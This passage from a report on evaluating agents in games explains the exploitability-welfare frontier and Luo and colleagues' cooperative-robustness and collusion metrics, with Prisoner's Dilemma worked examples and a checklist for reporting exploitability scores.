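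An evaluator can report the players' total payoff and the most any player could gain by deviating as separate numbers, rather than combining them into one score. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) calls the best available combinations of the two the exploitability-welfare frontier. For each tolerance ε, the frontier gives the highest total payoff of any joint strategy in which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone to a fixed action. The joint strategy may use a mediator's recommendations, so with ε = 0 it is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

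Their Prisoner's Dilemma uses this report's payoffs divided by five. On their scale, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.1 increases the total payoff from 0.4 to 1.0. The table shows the corner points of the frontier on this report's scale, and we calculated the last row ourselves.

| Largest gain from deviating | Highest total payoff | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Both defect |
| 0.5 | 5 | A coin toss decides which one cooperates while the other defects |
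| 2 | 6 | Both cooperate |

The frontier is a straight line between these points. Each unit of tolerance adds 6 to the total at first but only 2/3 after the coin toss. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar prove that in every game, the returns never increase along the frontier. In the Stag Hunt, and therefore in the running game, the frontier is flat. Both-Joint has the highest possible total and neither firm gains by leaving it, so there is no trade-off to report.

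"Exploitability" here means the gain from deviating, which can be much smaller than the victim's loss. With the coin toss, each player averages 2.5. If one ignores the coin and always defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.5, so the deviator gains 0.5 and the victim loses 2. If both had agreed to cooperate, a defector would gain 2 and the victim would lose 3. An evaluator who wants to know how badly an agent could do must also report the victim's payoff.

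The frontier describes what is possible in a game, so an evaluator still has to place the agents' actual play on the graph. It can also be impractical to compute, since even finding its value at ε = 0 is NP-hard for many kinds of large game with a compact description, including congestion games.

Luo and colleagues have a version for a single policy, called cooperative robustness. They pair the policy with a best-responding opponent and report both players' payoffs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a patient opponent, the long-run average payoffs per round are as follows.

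| Agent | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

High payoffs for both players indicate cooperation that a self-interested opponent wants to maintain. Low payoffs for both indicate an agent that is safe but gets little, and a large gap between the payoffs indicates exploitation. An evaluator can see these differences without choosing an equilibrium, but still needs some standard of comparison to decide what counts as "high".

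Luo and colleagues assume that a best-responding opponent with several equally good options takes the one that is worst for the agent. Milec and colleagues mention the opposite convention for leader-follower games. An agent's floor can therefore depend on which convention the evaluator adopts.

Averaging the two payoffs would hide the exploitation. Luo and colleagues also use a collusion index, which is 0% when the players' average payoff equals that of one-round competition and 100% when it is as high as possible. If we apply it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that always cooperates and its exploiter average 2.5 and score 75%, although the cooperator gets nothing. In the pricing games the index was designed for, a high score is also bad for consumers, whose losses don't appear in either firm's payoff.

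### What to report

An evaluator who publishes an exploitability score should state the following.

- The type of opponent, which may be hostile, best-responding or drawn from a particular population, and how a best-responding opponent breaks ties.
- The reference and its payoff to the agent, along with the rule used to select it and whether mixed and correlated equilibria were eligible.
- The welfare function, if the reference depends on one, including any disagreement payoffs and whose interests it counts.
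- The payoff units for each player, and the reason for treating them as comparable if the method adds or compares payoffs across players.
- The normalisation, including the points that count as 0 and 1, any limits on extreme scores and the method of averaging over games.

For always Safe in the running game, a complete entry might read: "The floor payoff is 3, against a best-responding opponent. The reference is both-Joint, the Nash equilibrium with the largest total payoff, which gives the agent 4. Both firms' payoffs are in the same units, and the score is not normalised. The score is 4 − 3 = 1." A reader who thinks both-Safe is the fairer reference can replace the 4 with a 3 and get a score of 0.
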